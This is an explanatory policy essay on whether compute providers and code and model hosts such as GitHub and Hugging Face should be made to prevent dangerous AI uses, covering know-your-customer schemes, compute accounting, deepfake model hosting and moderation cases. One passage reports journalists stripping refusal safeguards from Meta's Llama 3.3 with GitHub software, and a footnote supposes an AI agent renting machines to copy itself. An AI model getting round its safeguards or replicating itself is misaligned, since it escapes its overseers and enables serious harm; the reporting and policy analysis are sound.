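# Should cloud compute providers and code-hosting platforms be responsible for preventing dangerous uses of AI?

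## What compute providers and code hosts supply, and why they are asked to act

Most AI developers rent the computing power they need to build and run models from a compute provider, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure that rents out machines in its data centres. Most also download software and finished models from a code host, a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face where users share them. Both are suppliers to AI developers. Researchers and governments disagree about whether suppliers should have a legal duty to stop customers from building or using dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here means a system with a dangerous capability, one that could give someone serious help in causing grave harm, for example with biological weapons, cyberattacks or sexual images of real people.

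### From chip to harm

Suppose a company trains a language model and gives it away, and a stranger later misuses it. Several suppliers are involved, and each knows something different.

The model starts as a calculation on AI chips, which are processors that carry out many multiplications at once. Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. According to *Who owns the world's compute?* by the research organisation Epoch AI, Google holds around a quarter of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, roughly three quarters of it in TPUs. A chip maker knows its direct buyers and can decline to sell to them, but it usually knows little about the jobs that run on its chips in somebody else's data centre.

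The company in this example rents a cluster, thousands of chips wired together, for several weeks. The compute provider then holds the customer's account and payment details, along with records of how much computing the customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what compute providers could do for regulators, points out that providers already collect such data for billing and for running their own machines. The provider cannot check what data the customer trains on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, unless it gets direct access to the customer's code and data. It can, however, refuse the account, limit the number of chips or shut the job down.

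During training, software adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine what the model does, until its predictions are good. The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), it takes. For example, a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice manages 40% of that, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so 10,000 such chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. Policymakers have used this measure to decide which models deserve attention. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives two such thresholds: the EU's AI Act places additional requirements on general models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) required reports on models above 10²⁶.

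Next the company publishes the model on a model host, a code host that stores AI models. This makes it an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, run them and alter them. If the company had instead kept the parameters private and let customers send requests to its own servers through an API, it could have watched the requests and closed accounts. It mostly cannot do that with open weights. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that even a group of companies that campaigned for open weights in July 2026 conceded that developers have less control after release. The host has the file, its description and the uploader's account. It can run the model to see what it does, reject the upload, ask users to identify themselves before downloading, or delete the page, but deletion does not affect copies that people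 have already taken.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) recounts how, in 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to adapt it to a new purpose. Kilcher named the result GPT-4chan and ran it as a chatbot on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times before he switched it off. He then released a video about the project and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive was still prepared to leave the model online, with more warnings and without the page's built-in tool for trying it out. Staff later blocked access altogether.

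The bot had already finished posting by then, so the block could only limit further use. One user objected to the block, arguing that "a model is a tool". Researchers could have used the same file to study how to detect toxic speech. The host could inspect Kilcher's model but couldn't tell what each person who downloaded it intended to do with it.

Anyone who wants to run such a model for a bad purpose needs a machine. If they rent one, their account looks to the compute provider much like any other small account with some internet traffic. The provider can close it after a complaint. If they run the model on a computer at home, no compute provider is involved.

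### The kinds of supplier, and their size

The largest compute providers are general-purpose clouds, often called hyperscalers, which sell storage, databases and ordinary computing along with AI chips. Specialist GPU clouds, or "neoclouds", concentrate on clusters of AI chips. heise online's *Cloud Market* (2025) gives CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda as examples. Resellers buy capacity from a bigger provider and sell it on, which complicates any duty to check customers because the bigger provider's billing records may list the reseller instead of the person running the job. Other firms run open-weight models on their own servers and sell the answers, so the customer never handles a chip or a parameter file. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer only ready-configured models from their definition of a compute provider, although customers' requests pass through these services'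 software, which doesn't happen with a plain cloud.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data do not cover every owner, and the estimate compares chips by their top speed, which is only a rough guide to the work they do. The share of capacity these companies own can also differ from their share of the rental market, because they use some of their chips themselves. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, and Meta uses much of its capacity itself.

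The rental market has more small providers. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, with 26% going to AWS, 19% to Microsoft and 16% to Google, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). The three companies' combined share was 61%, down from 62% a year before. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX (which bought the AI developer xAI this year) 3%, and CoreWeave 2%. These shares cover all cloud services, of which AI accounts for about a third, so they only roughly indicate who rents out AI chips. Synergy also found that fast-growing neoclouds are taking market share from many established providers, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

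OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most advanced AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google and Meta mostly supply themselves. SpaceX trains its own models and rents out spare capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. A rule that covered only customers would therefore reach OpenAI but might miss Google, so Heim and colleagues want any duty to cover computing that a company provides to itself.

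Code hosts differ mainly in what they store. Software repositories such as GitHub store source code and the history of changes to it. Model hosts such as Hugging Face store parameters and training data, and many let visitors try a model on the page; Civitai does this for models that generate images. Package registries, such as PyPI for the Python language, distribute ready-made components that other programs fetch automatically during installation, so a harmful package can spread without anyone choosing to download it. These categories overlap: GitHub also hosts many AI models, and Gorwa and Veale study it alongside Hugging Face and Civitai.

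GitHub held 630 million projects in the autumn of 2025, including 4.3 million AI projects, according to its yearly survey, *Octoverse* (2025). A year later it had more than 225 million developers, who had made 34.3 billion commits (saved changes to code) in twelve months, according to the summary of the 2026 survey in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). In September 2026, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), up from 17% in March. Hugging Face is smaller but almost wholly devoted to AI. Nvidia's chief executive said it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets when he announced an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

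If that purchase goes through, Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, will own the best-known model host, much as Microsoft already owns both a large cloud and GitHub. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. NDTV, citing unnamed sources, reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a main channel for distributing AI.

### Gatekeepers and customer checks

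The person who misuses an AI model may be anonymous, abroad, penniless or indifferent to punishment. Legislators sometimes respond to such wrongdoers by imposing a gatekeeper duty, which legally requires a third party to prevent wrongdoing by withholding a service that the wrongdoer needs. This duty makes most sense where the authorities have trouble reaching the wrongdoer and the third party can withhold the service at little expense and without turning away many innocent customers.

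Heim and colleagues use the wider term "regulatory intermediary" and give several precedents. Airlines must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding in certain cases. Some countries require telecommunications companies to keep records of their customers' activity for a set time. Banks must verify identities, keep records and act against illicit money flows. Laws against child sexual abuse material also require compute providers to detect and report it. For AI, Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and, in some cases, enforcers.

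The bank's duty is called know-your-customer, or KYC. The basic form requires a company to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Stricter forms also require the company to ask what the customer wants the service for. KYC is a lighter demand than a duty to find and stop dangerous projects, because the company doesn't have to inspect the customer's work. It also achieves less on its own. It gives the authorities a name to look up and lets the company refuse a buyer on a prohibited list, but a customer who intends harm will still pass if their papers are in order. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield would apply KYC only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI computing, which would spare nearly all ordinary cloud users. The US government has since addressed remote access to AI chips in a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce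 Department that runs export controls.

### Stopping development and stopping use

A supplier might help prevent someone from developing a dangerous model, or from adapting or running an existing one. People on both sides of the debate often use evidence about one of these tasks to argue about the other.

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue that nobody can acquire or use so many without attracting attention. These jobs draw a lot of power and run for weeks or longer, which leaves time to ask questions. Few providers can host them, and few customers can pay for them. A provider can also roughly infer the type of job from outside, which is called workload classification. For example, machines answering users' requests need constant internet traffic, whereas machines training a model usually read data stored nearby.

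Adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one. At the speed assumed earlier, a fine-tuning job of 10²⁰ FLOP would occupy a single chip for about three days, and a great many providers could supply that chip. Running the finished model for one user can take even less compute. A compute provider trying to catch such jobs would have to look into a very large number of small accounts, nearly all of them harmless. Code hosts matter more for adaptation than for training, because someone adapting another developer's model has to get it from somewhere. If a developer trains a model on rented chips and never publishes it, a model host may have nothing to remove.

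Size does not separate the two tasks perfectly. Serving a popular model to the public takes a huge amount of computing, even though each individual misuse within that traffic is small. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to answering users. Some specialised models also take little computing to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP, which 100 of the chips in the earlier illustration could do in a month. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield accept that controls on computing suit such models badly, since a limit low enough to catch a dangerous one would also catch many harmless models of the same size. They add that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability, so a job that stands out today may not in a few years.

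The debate has three main positions. Advocates of duties on compute providers want them to know their large customers, keep records of large AI jobs and refuse service to those who break the rules. Advocates of duties on code and model hosts want them to restrict or remove models and tools that are likely to cause serious harm. Defenders of neutral suppliers want responsibility to rest with the people who develop or misuse AI, not with the companies whose machines and websites they use.

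## The case for holding compute providers responsible

In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the chips from cloud providers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed making compute providers identify their largest AI customers, keep records on them and report some of them to the US government. They opposed a complete ban on rentals to China because they expected it to lose American providers business and push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips or non-American clouds. They also wanted the records because American developers can train models with dangerous capabilities too.

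### Why a rental is easier to control than a sale

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's computing power by closing the account. A chip seller can't take back a chip once it has left the country, and can't easily find out what the buyer does with it. The buyer can resell it, or collect small shipments until they add up to a large cluster. Cloud providers also know how much computing each customer uses. A government can therefore leave small customers alone, restrict only the largest jobs, and change the limit later without recovering any hardware.

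Heim and Egan (2023) made this argument to the US Bureau of Industry and Security in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, comparing sales of physical chips with rentals. They wrote that a government controls only the first destination and first buyer of a physical chip, whereas a provider renting out chips can block whole countries, check individual customers continuously and cut them off at any time. They claimed less about a provider's ability to judge what a customer is doing, since the volume of computing indicates how large a project is, and perhaps how risky, but a customer's own account of its plans is hard to verify.

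Exported hardware is hard to track. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while the real machines were already in China. A cloud company doesn't have this problem with its own machines because it operates them every day.

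The gap between chips and rentals has narrowed somewhat since 2023. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal, according to Avellar and Grunewald. But someone who knows where a chip is still wouldn't know who is using it or for what. The advantage of rentals also depends on the provider being honest and within the law's reach, because smugglers can rent out chips too.

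### What the scheme would collect and report

Egan and Heim would apply know-your-customer (KYC) checks only to customers whose total computing reaches a threshold. In 2023 they suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which would have covered a handful of projects. They later backed the 10²⁶ FLOP figure in President Biden's executive order, which excluded existing models but would cover the next generation. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms might justify lowering it and better defences against misuse might justify raising it.

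A customer above the threshold would give the provider its legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of its directors and board members. The provider would also identify the customer's key staff and beneficial owners (anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it) and record their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would check the information against official registries and ask in general terms what the computing is for. If the customer planned to sublet the machines, the provider would also look into the subtenants. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that such checks should also prevent an AI agent from renting machines to copy itself, since every account would have to belong to a legitimate legal entity.

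The provider would keep most of this on file and report only the customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. Suggested warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not freely supply;
- strong ties to a country of concern, for example through owners, board members or large flows of data;
- money from an unclear source;
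- a request for far more computing than developers typically use for today's leading models.

The last of these could apply to a reputable company. Egan and Heim include it because they also want the government to get early notice of sudden advances in AI.

Some customers buy computing gradually and don't know in advance how much they will use. For them, Egan and Heim propose that the provider keep a running total and set alerts at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would start identity checks before the customer reached the threshold, and would end access if the customer reached it without completing them. Billing records are enough for this, so the provider doesn't need to read the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use tiny amounts of computing, while the few who train leading models sign up for enormous amounts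 at the start.

A customer might try to stay under the threshold by splitting a job among several providers, much as money launderers break up large deposits. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customers through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. They acknowledge that competition law may restrict such exchanges and ask the US authorities for guidance. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a job becomes impractical if the threshold is set just above the computing used to train existing models. If the next generation of models needs ten times as much, the customer would have to find more than ten large providers and coordinate training across them. This argument is weaker for a customer who wants to exceed the threshold only slightly, because two providers would be enough.

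### Counting a customer's computing

Heim and colleagues call the running total "compute accounting". In its simplest form, the provider multiplies four numbers:

**total FLOP = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips**

The peak speed comes from the chip's specifications. Utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves, which is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The number of chips and the running time in seconds come from the bill.

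Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about 290 days. Heim and Egan calculate that 48,000 chips could finish in 60 days, at a cost of at least $350 million, assuming $5 per chip-hour. A customer with 10,000 chips would trigger the 50% alert after about 145 days and the 80% alert after about 230.

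Utilisation is the only one of the four numbers the provider can't get from its own specifications and bills. It can assume the worst case, that the chips ran at full speed throughout. An H100 customer would then reach 10²⁶ FLOP after only 28 million chip-hours, so the provider would begin its checks too early rather than too late. For a closer estimate, it could use counters built into the chips or measure their power use.

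A customer's total compute is also only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, because the customer may have trained several. Egan and Heim note that a developer's experiments can bring its total to between two and four times the compute used in the final training run. A provider therefore has reason to question a customer who passes 10²⁶ FLOP, but the customer may have a legitimate explanation.

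Heim and Egan conclude that a provider will very likely notice a training run of this size. At the time, fewer than a dozen organisations were training on that scale. A customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed the cluster specially. The provider may still know little about what the customer is making.

Heim and Egan argue for a legal duty even when a provider already knows its biggest customers, because some companies do only what the law requires, particularly when further checks could lose them a sale. Commercial checks also mainly establish whether a customer can pay, and they don't give a government consistent reports that it can compare across providers.

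### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues go beyond KYC and propose four roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They point out that governments learn about the most advanced AI projects largely from the companies that run them, and that these companies have growing reasons to hide things. A compute provider has its own records of the same activity, so it could help a regulator check a developer's report. It could also act if the developer broke the rules. These roles would supplement the duties on developers.

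As a **securer**, the provider protects its customers' models from theft and sabotage. It guards the building, updates the machines' built-in software, runs firewalls and keeps customers' jobs separate. Customers remain responsible for their own staff, passwords and data. The provider needs information about its machines and about who enters the building or the network, but it does not need to look inside the models. This role matters because a thief who copies a model's parameters also escapes any safeguards the developer placed around it. Heim and colleagues think that present measures, combined with good practice by the customer, can stop most opportunistic attackers but are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. They want stricter standards for any provider that hosts the most advanced models.

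A **record keeper** stores the account and usage data that providers already collect, including the internet addresses customers log in from. After an incident, investigators could use these records to find out who had trained or run the system involved. Governments could also use combined figures, without customers' names, to track changes in AI development. The provider would keep detailed records confidential unless a regulator needed them for enforcement or a court case. The records would not include customers' code, training data or model parameters.

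The **verifier** has a more active role. It confirms who the customer is and compares what the customer says about a computing job with what the machines are doing. Suppose a developer tells the government that it is training several small models, none large enough to need a report. The provider could check the number of chips, the traffic between them and their power use to see whether the pattern looks more like one large training run. Heim and colleagues compare this with a tax audit. For less risky customers, occasional checks might be enough, and the provider would contact the regulator only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

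These signals can't show what data a developer used or which safety tests it ran, and Heim and colleagues rule out general access to customers' code and data. They hope confidential computing will eventually fill part of the gap. It uses a protected area inside a chip, so that a customer could prove one fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, while keeping everything else hidden. Its developers have not yet fully tested it for this purpose. Some forms could also make a provider's work harder, since companies sell them to customers as a way to keep the provider from seeing their code and data.

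As an **enforcer**, a provider uses its control over accounts and machines to make customers follow the rules. It could require proof that a developer had notified the government before starting a large training run. It might act on its own findings, or on information from the police that it could not have discovered itself. Providers routinely close accounts, and to do so they only need to know which account to close. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because a provider usually can't tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues would pair these powers with an appeals process, and they want the law to state when a developer may and may not have computing on a given scale.

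These roles are narrower than a general duty to prevent harm. A provider could meet every requirement and still host a model that someone later misused, as long as the customer had identified itself truthfully and followed the rules for developers. Heim and colleagues aim their proposal at the most advanced general models. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss smaller specialised models, including some that already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and leave those models to other safeguards.

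### Extending the duty to running models

Egan and Heim left the running of finished models for later work, but Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that regulators can no longer wait to address it. Ansari finds that the main existing compute thresholds, including the EU's, count only the computing used in training. Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer, letting it try a problem many times, or connecting it to tools and memory so that it works as an agent. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts, which is 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

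Part of the extension is simple, because a company that serves a popular model to the public may rent thousands of chips for months, and the provider can identify that company and count its chip-hours as it would for training. Heim and colleagues already include such customers. They reason that the computing used to run a model roughly tracks how many copies are active and how fast they work, so regulators could watch the largest deployments most closely. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check that could cover both training and running models if export controls come to include cloud access. Customers who used more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter would declare a purpose, and the provider would compare it with their known business. Unusually heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for example, might prompt questions. But Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as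 low, because a capable adversary can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the computing.

Ansari would extend KYC and record-keeping to the people and programs that send requests to a model. These checks are much harder than checks on training. A large training contract involves one identifiable company, takes time to negotiate and leaves weeks or months for questions. A request may last a few seconds and often comes from a program. The account may belong to an app with thousands of users, or one person may spread a project over many accounts so that none looks suspicious. No FLOP threshold can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, since both may use the same tiny amount of computing.

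The provider would therefore have to judge what the requests contain. If a service received 10 million requests a day and its filter wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand, its staff would face about 10,000 false alarms every day, whereas a provider checking large training contracts may have only a few customers to review in a year. Reading requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that counting chip-hours does not. One of the main attractions of Egan and Heim's scheme, that the provider never has to look at what its customers are doing, would be lost. A company that only rents out machines often can't see the requests, so this duty would fall mainly on whoever operates the model.

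Ansari's study covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how models are run, and 15 of them rest on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari counts on them only where the company operating the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, and rates none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The ratings apply to the big commercial services, so they offer little reassurance about models that people run on their own computers.

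### Providers that compete with their customers

Microsoft asked for duties of this kind in May 2023, before Egan and Heim published their scheme. Under its proposal to "know your cloud, customers and content", developers of powerful models would know which cloud their models run on, the company dealing directly with a customer would know the customer's identity when the use is sensitive, and the public would be able to recognise AI-generated material. Egan and Heim treat Microsoft's position as a sign of goodwill that the government could build on. They also advise the government to seek outside expertise, so that the companies it regulates don't end up writing the rules.

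That advice is sensible, since Microsoft can afford compliance staff more easily than a small GPU cloud can. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new duties could keep smaller firms out of the market and leave more of it to the largest providers. They also report that in 2023 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, whose members are industry executives, criticised a broader US plan to verify every foreign cloud customer. The committee raised concerns about privacy and competitiveness, and doubted that the plan would do much to prevent cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues argue that limiting the duty to the largest AI customers avoids much of the problem.

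The limit doesn't help with conflicts of interest, which are most serious among these customers. Anthropic, for instance, rents computing power from Google and SpaceX, which both train models that compete with its own. A provider with the power to question, report or suspend its customers could use that power to delay a rival. Heim and colleagues worry more that a provider with a financial stake in a developer might help it hide a violation, because both profit from rapid progress.

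Heim and colleagues propose remedies for both dangers. The government would set the conditions for access, so that a provider could not invent stricter ones for a competitor. Other rules would require providers to be sufficiently independent of their customers and to offer fair access to computing. A provider that broke these rules could lose its operating licence or its supply of advanced chips. Heim and colleagues also suggest using competition law to limit the closest partnerships, and they note that many industries already restrict how the owner of a platform may do business on it. Spot checks and protection for whistleblowers would help regulators find violations that neither the provider nor its customer wanted to report.

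Fixed rules work best for simple decisions, such as whether a customer is on the Entity List or has completed its identity checks. They work less well when a provider has to decide whether a pattern of activity is suspicious enough to report, or whether to pause a job while it investigates. A developer could lose its lead during a pause of a few weeks, even if it later won an appeal. That risk would be smaller if providers reported their suspicions but only the regulator could suspend a job, except in an emergency.

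The duties are also hard to apply to companies that train models in their own data centres, because a company has little reason to report itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to inspect these data centres directly.

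## The case for holding code and model hosts responsible

Duties on compute providers would largely miss people who adapt a finished model on a single rented chip, so some advocates focus on the sites where those people get the model. They argue that a host should share responsibility for the results of a harmful model because it makes the model easier to find, download and often run.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) make this argument about AI-generated sexual videos of real people in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. A few companies develop the open-weight models used to make these videos, and a few sites distribute the models to many more people who modify or use them. They conclude that a host foreseeably amplifies the harm if it doesn't look for models built for this abuse and remove them. They accept that hosts can't stop the abuse altogether, but they think making it slower or harder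 still reduces it.

### A model is both content and a tool

Social media companies have long had rules for posts and videos, but Gorwa and Veale argue that such rules fit AI models badly. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks the rules, but a model may contain illegal material that nobody can see by opening the file. It can also produce endless new material that its developer never anticipated.

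Models contain some of their training data because they memorise it. Researchers test for this by giving a model the start of a passage from the data and checking whether it continues with the original words. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, has memorised at least 1% of its training data, according to research that Gorwa and Veale cite. They argue that if a simple prompt can make a model produce an illegal text or image, storing the model is much like storing a compressed copy of the file.

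Models can also produce material that never appeared in that form in the data. A language model can combine facts from several sources into a revealing profile of a private person, and an audio model can imitate a real person's voice saying things that person never said. Social media companies catch many illegal images by matching uploads against lists of known ones, but that doesn't work for images that are created only when a user requests them.

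Gorwa and Veale suggest that a host treating models as tools could act on what the developer intended, what users have done or what users could do. Intent is the easiest to judge because a model's name and description often reveal it, though an uploader can lie. Acting on actual misuse requires finding out what people do with the model on their own machines. Acting on possible misuse requires staff who can test a model and predict its effects. Gorwa and Veale compare this last option to strict liability, which makes a company responsible even if it intended no harm and knew of none. Almost any capable general model could be used to do some harm, so a host under such a rule would have reason to refuse many models.

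### How three hosts have decided

GitHub faced these questions with ordinary software before AI models became common. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that it remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, arguing that the program bypassed copy protection. GitHub removed the program, then restored it, apparently on legal advice that the program did not bypass copy protection, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight similar demands.

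In 2021 GitHub deleted code that demonstrated how to attack Microsoft's Exchange mail software, because hacking groups were already exploiting the same flaws. Security researchers protested, since they routinely publish such code once a fix is out, and some suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner, Microsoft. GitHub then proposed to ban malware that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting users, it settled on a narrower rule based on how people used code rather than what the code could do. The rule banned using GitHub's servers to deliver malware in an attack.

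Hugging Face has sometimes relied on other people's licences to justify removing models. In 2023 it removed a model that apparently imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which prohibited political activities. Hugging Face had partly redacted the removal request, so outsiders could not tell whether it came from the software's developers, a government or somebody else. In 2021 GitHub had received a request claiming that similar models broke Chinese law, and it apparently declined to remove them worldwide. Gorwa and Veale doubt that Hugging Face should enforce whatever terms a developer writes, and they note that many countries would treat the singing model as legitimate satire. Any duty on hosts risks the removal of legitimate models, because a host that fears punishment for leaving a model up has little reason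 to defend one that only offends somebody powerful.

Civitai had hardly any moderation when it opened in late 2022. By mid-2023, after complaints from users, it had banned sexual images of real people, but it sent a model for human review only if the uploader had labelled it as representing a real person or a minor. Someone making a model for abuse had no reason to add the label. Civitai also let users offer rewards to anyone who would build a model of a particular real person. It did not ban all models designed to imitate real people until May 2025, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Advocates of a legal duty can cite the ban as evidence that hosts respond to outside pressure.

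### Evidence of harm

The best evidence concerns sexual images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined models on Civitai and Hugging Face derived from Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image generators. It used names, descriptions and tags to identify more than 34,000 downloadable models intended to produce images of identifiable people, the vast majority of them on Civitai. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the paper, 96% targeted women, and many showed signs that their makers intended them for non-consensual sexual images. This method does not show how many abusive images people made with the models.

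Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after banning such models in 2025, and users copied some of them to Hugging Face. In 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter used a list of the deleted models from two University of Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face that July. Most imitated female celebrities, though two imitated Vladimir Putin, which people might use to mock him. Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent but had no explicit rule against models of real people. Many of the copies also had names such as "Test model", so a moderator could not have told from the page what they were for.

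About a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified dozens of models on the site with explicit file names and a plainly sexual purpose. Most were add-ons for pornographic image generators. One model, intended for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been online for almost five months. A few accounts had uploaded much of the material. Hugging Face told Transformer that its team was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. When Transformer sent the addresses of the models, the company removed some, left others up and did not ban the accounts. The difficulty of judging models, which Gorwa and Veale point out, hardly explains this response, since the file names made the purpose clear and Transformer had told the company where to find the models.

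Hugging Face runs small apps called "Spaces" that let visitors try a model in a web browser, often for free. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study by the technology watchdog AI Forensics, collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the finished images or videos, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The researchers then asked the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces to undress a computer-generated woman, and seven did so.

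Bouchaud and Semenzin also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. They used a language model to classify the 1,081 different requests they received, and checked a sample of its answers. They classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 53 requests, concerned a minor. They treat the 73% as a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But to protect privacy they recorded no account details, so a few persistent users may have sent many of the requests. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, the requests came from people using ordinary-looking tools on a mainstream site, which suggests the problem is not confined to obscure forums.

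Developers train many open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the parameters can undo that training. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, describes how the Financial Times' reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using software from GitHub and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered dangerous questions that the original had refused. The reporters and the safety group Alice also found that altered models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and the sexual exploitation of children.

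The software's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also put the number of such models on Hugging Face in the thousands, without explaining how they counted. Download counts don't show why people wanted the models, and many may have just disliked being refused. The newspaper's test also doesn't establish whether the answers were accurate enough to help someone build a weapon. The evidence that hosts contribute to harm is therefore much stronger for sexual images, where the output is itself the harm, than for biological weapons, where an attacker still needs materials and skill.

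### What a host can do, and what it costs users

Hosts have accepted some responsibility in principle. In April 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies and campaign groups, held a workshop with GitHub on the risks of open models. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which draws on that workshop, lists 15 measures for preventing, detecting and responding to misuse. It calls for clear and consistent moderation of hosted models, including enforcement against models tailored to make non-consensual sexual images. It also says that a host which runs models may be able to monitor their use much as an app developer can.

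In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), GitHub welcomed the result as an important step forward. In guidance that November, Partnership on AI (2024) divided responsibility among the companies that train models, adapt them, host them or build apps on them. All of this is voluntary. Srikumar and colleagues also warn that when so many companies share responsibility, nobody may deal with some risks.

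The mildest measure is a **warning** that users must click past. It takes a few seconds and may help people who would otherwise use a model carelessly, but it doesn't stop those who want the harmful output. A host can also **remove a model from search** and from its lists of popular models while leaving the page up. Fewer people then come across it by chance, but researchers looking for such models may miss it too. The host can do this without announcing it, so the developer may not notice. Hiding models from search would have achieved little against those that 404 Media found, since their uploaders had already disguised them.

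**Refusing to run a model while still storing it** has more effect on casual abusers. Hugging Face can switch off the tool for trying a model on its page, close a Space, or disable the buttons that set a model up on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The people who sent requests to AI Forensics' Spaces were using free apps that needed no installation, and some of them probably wouldn't bother to run a model themselves. But students, journalists and others without a suitable computer would also lose access, and a skilled abuser could still download the model.

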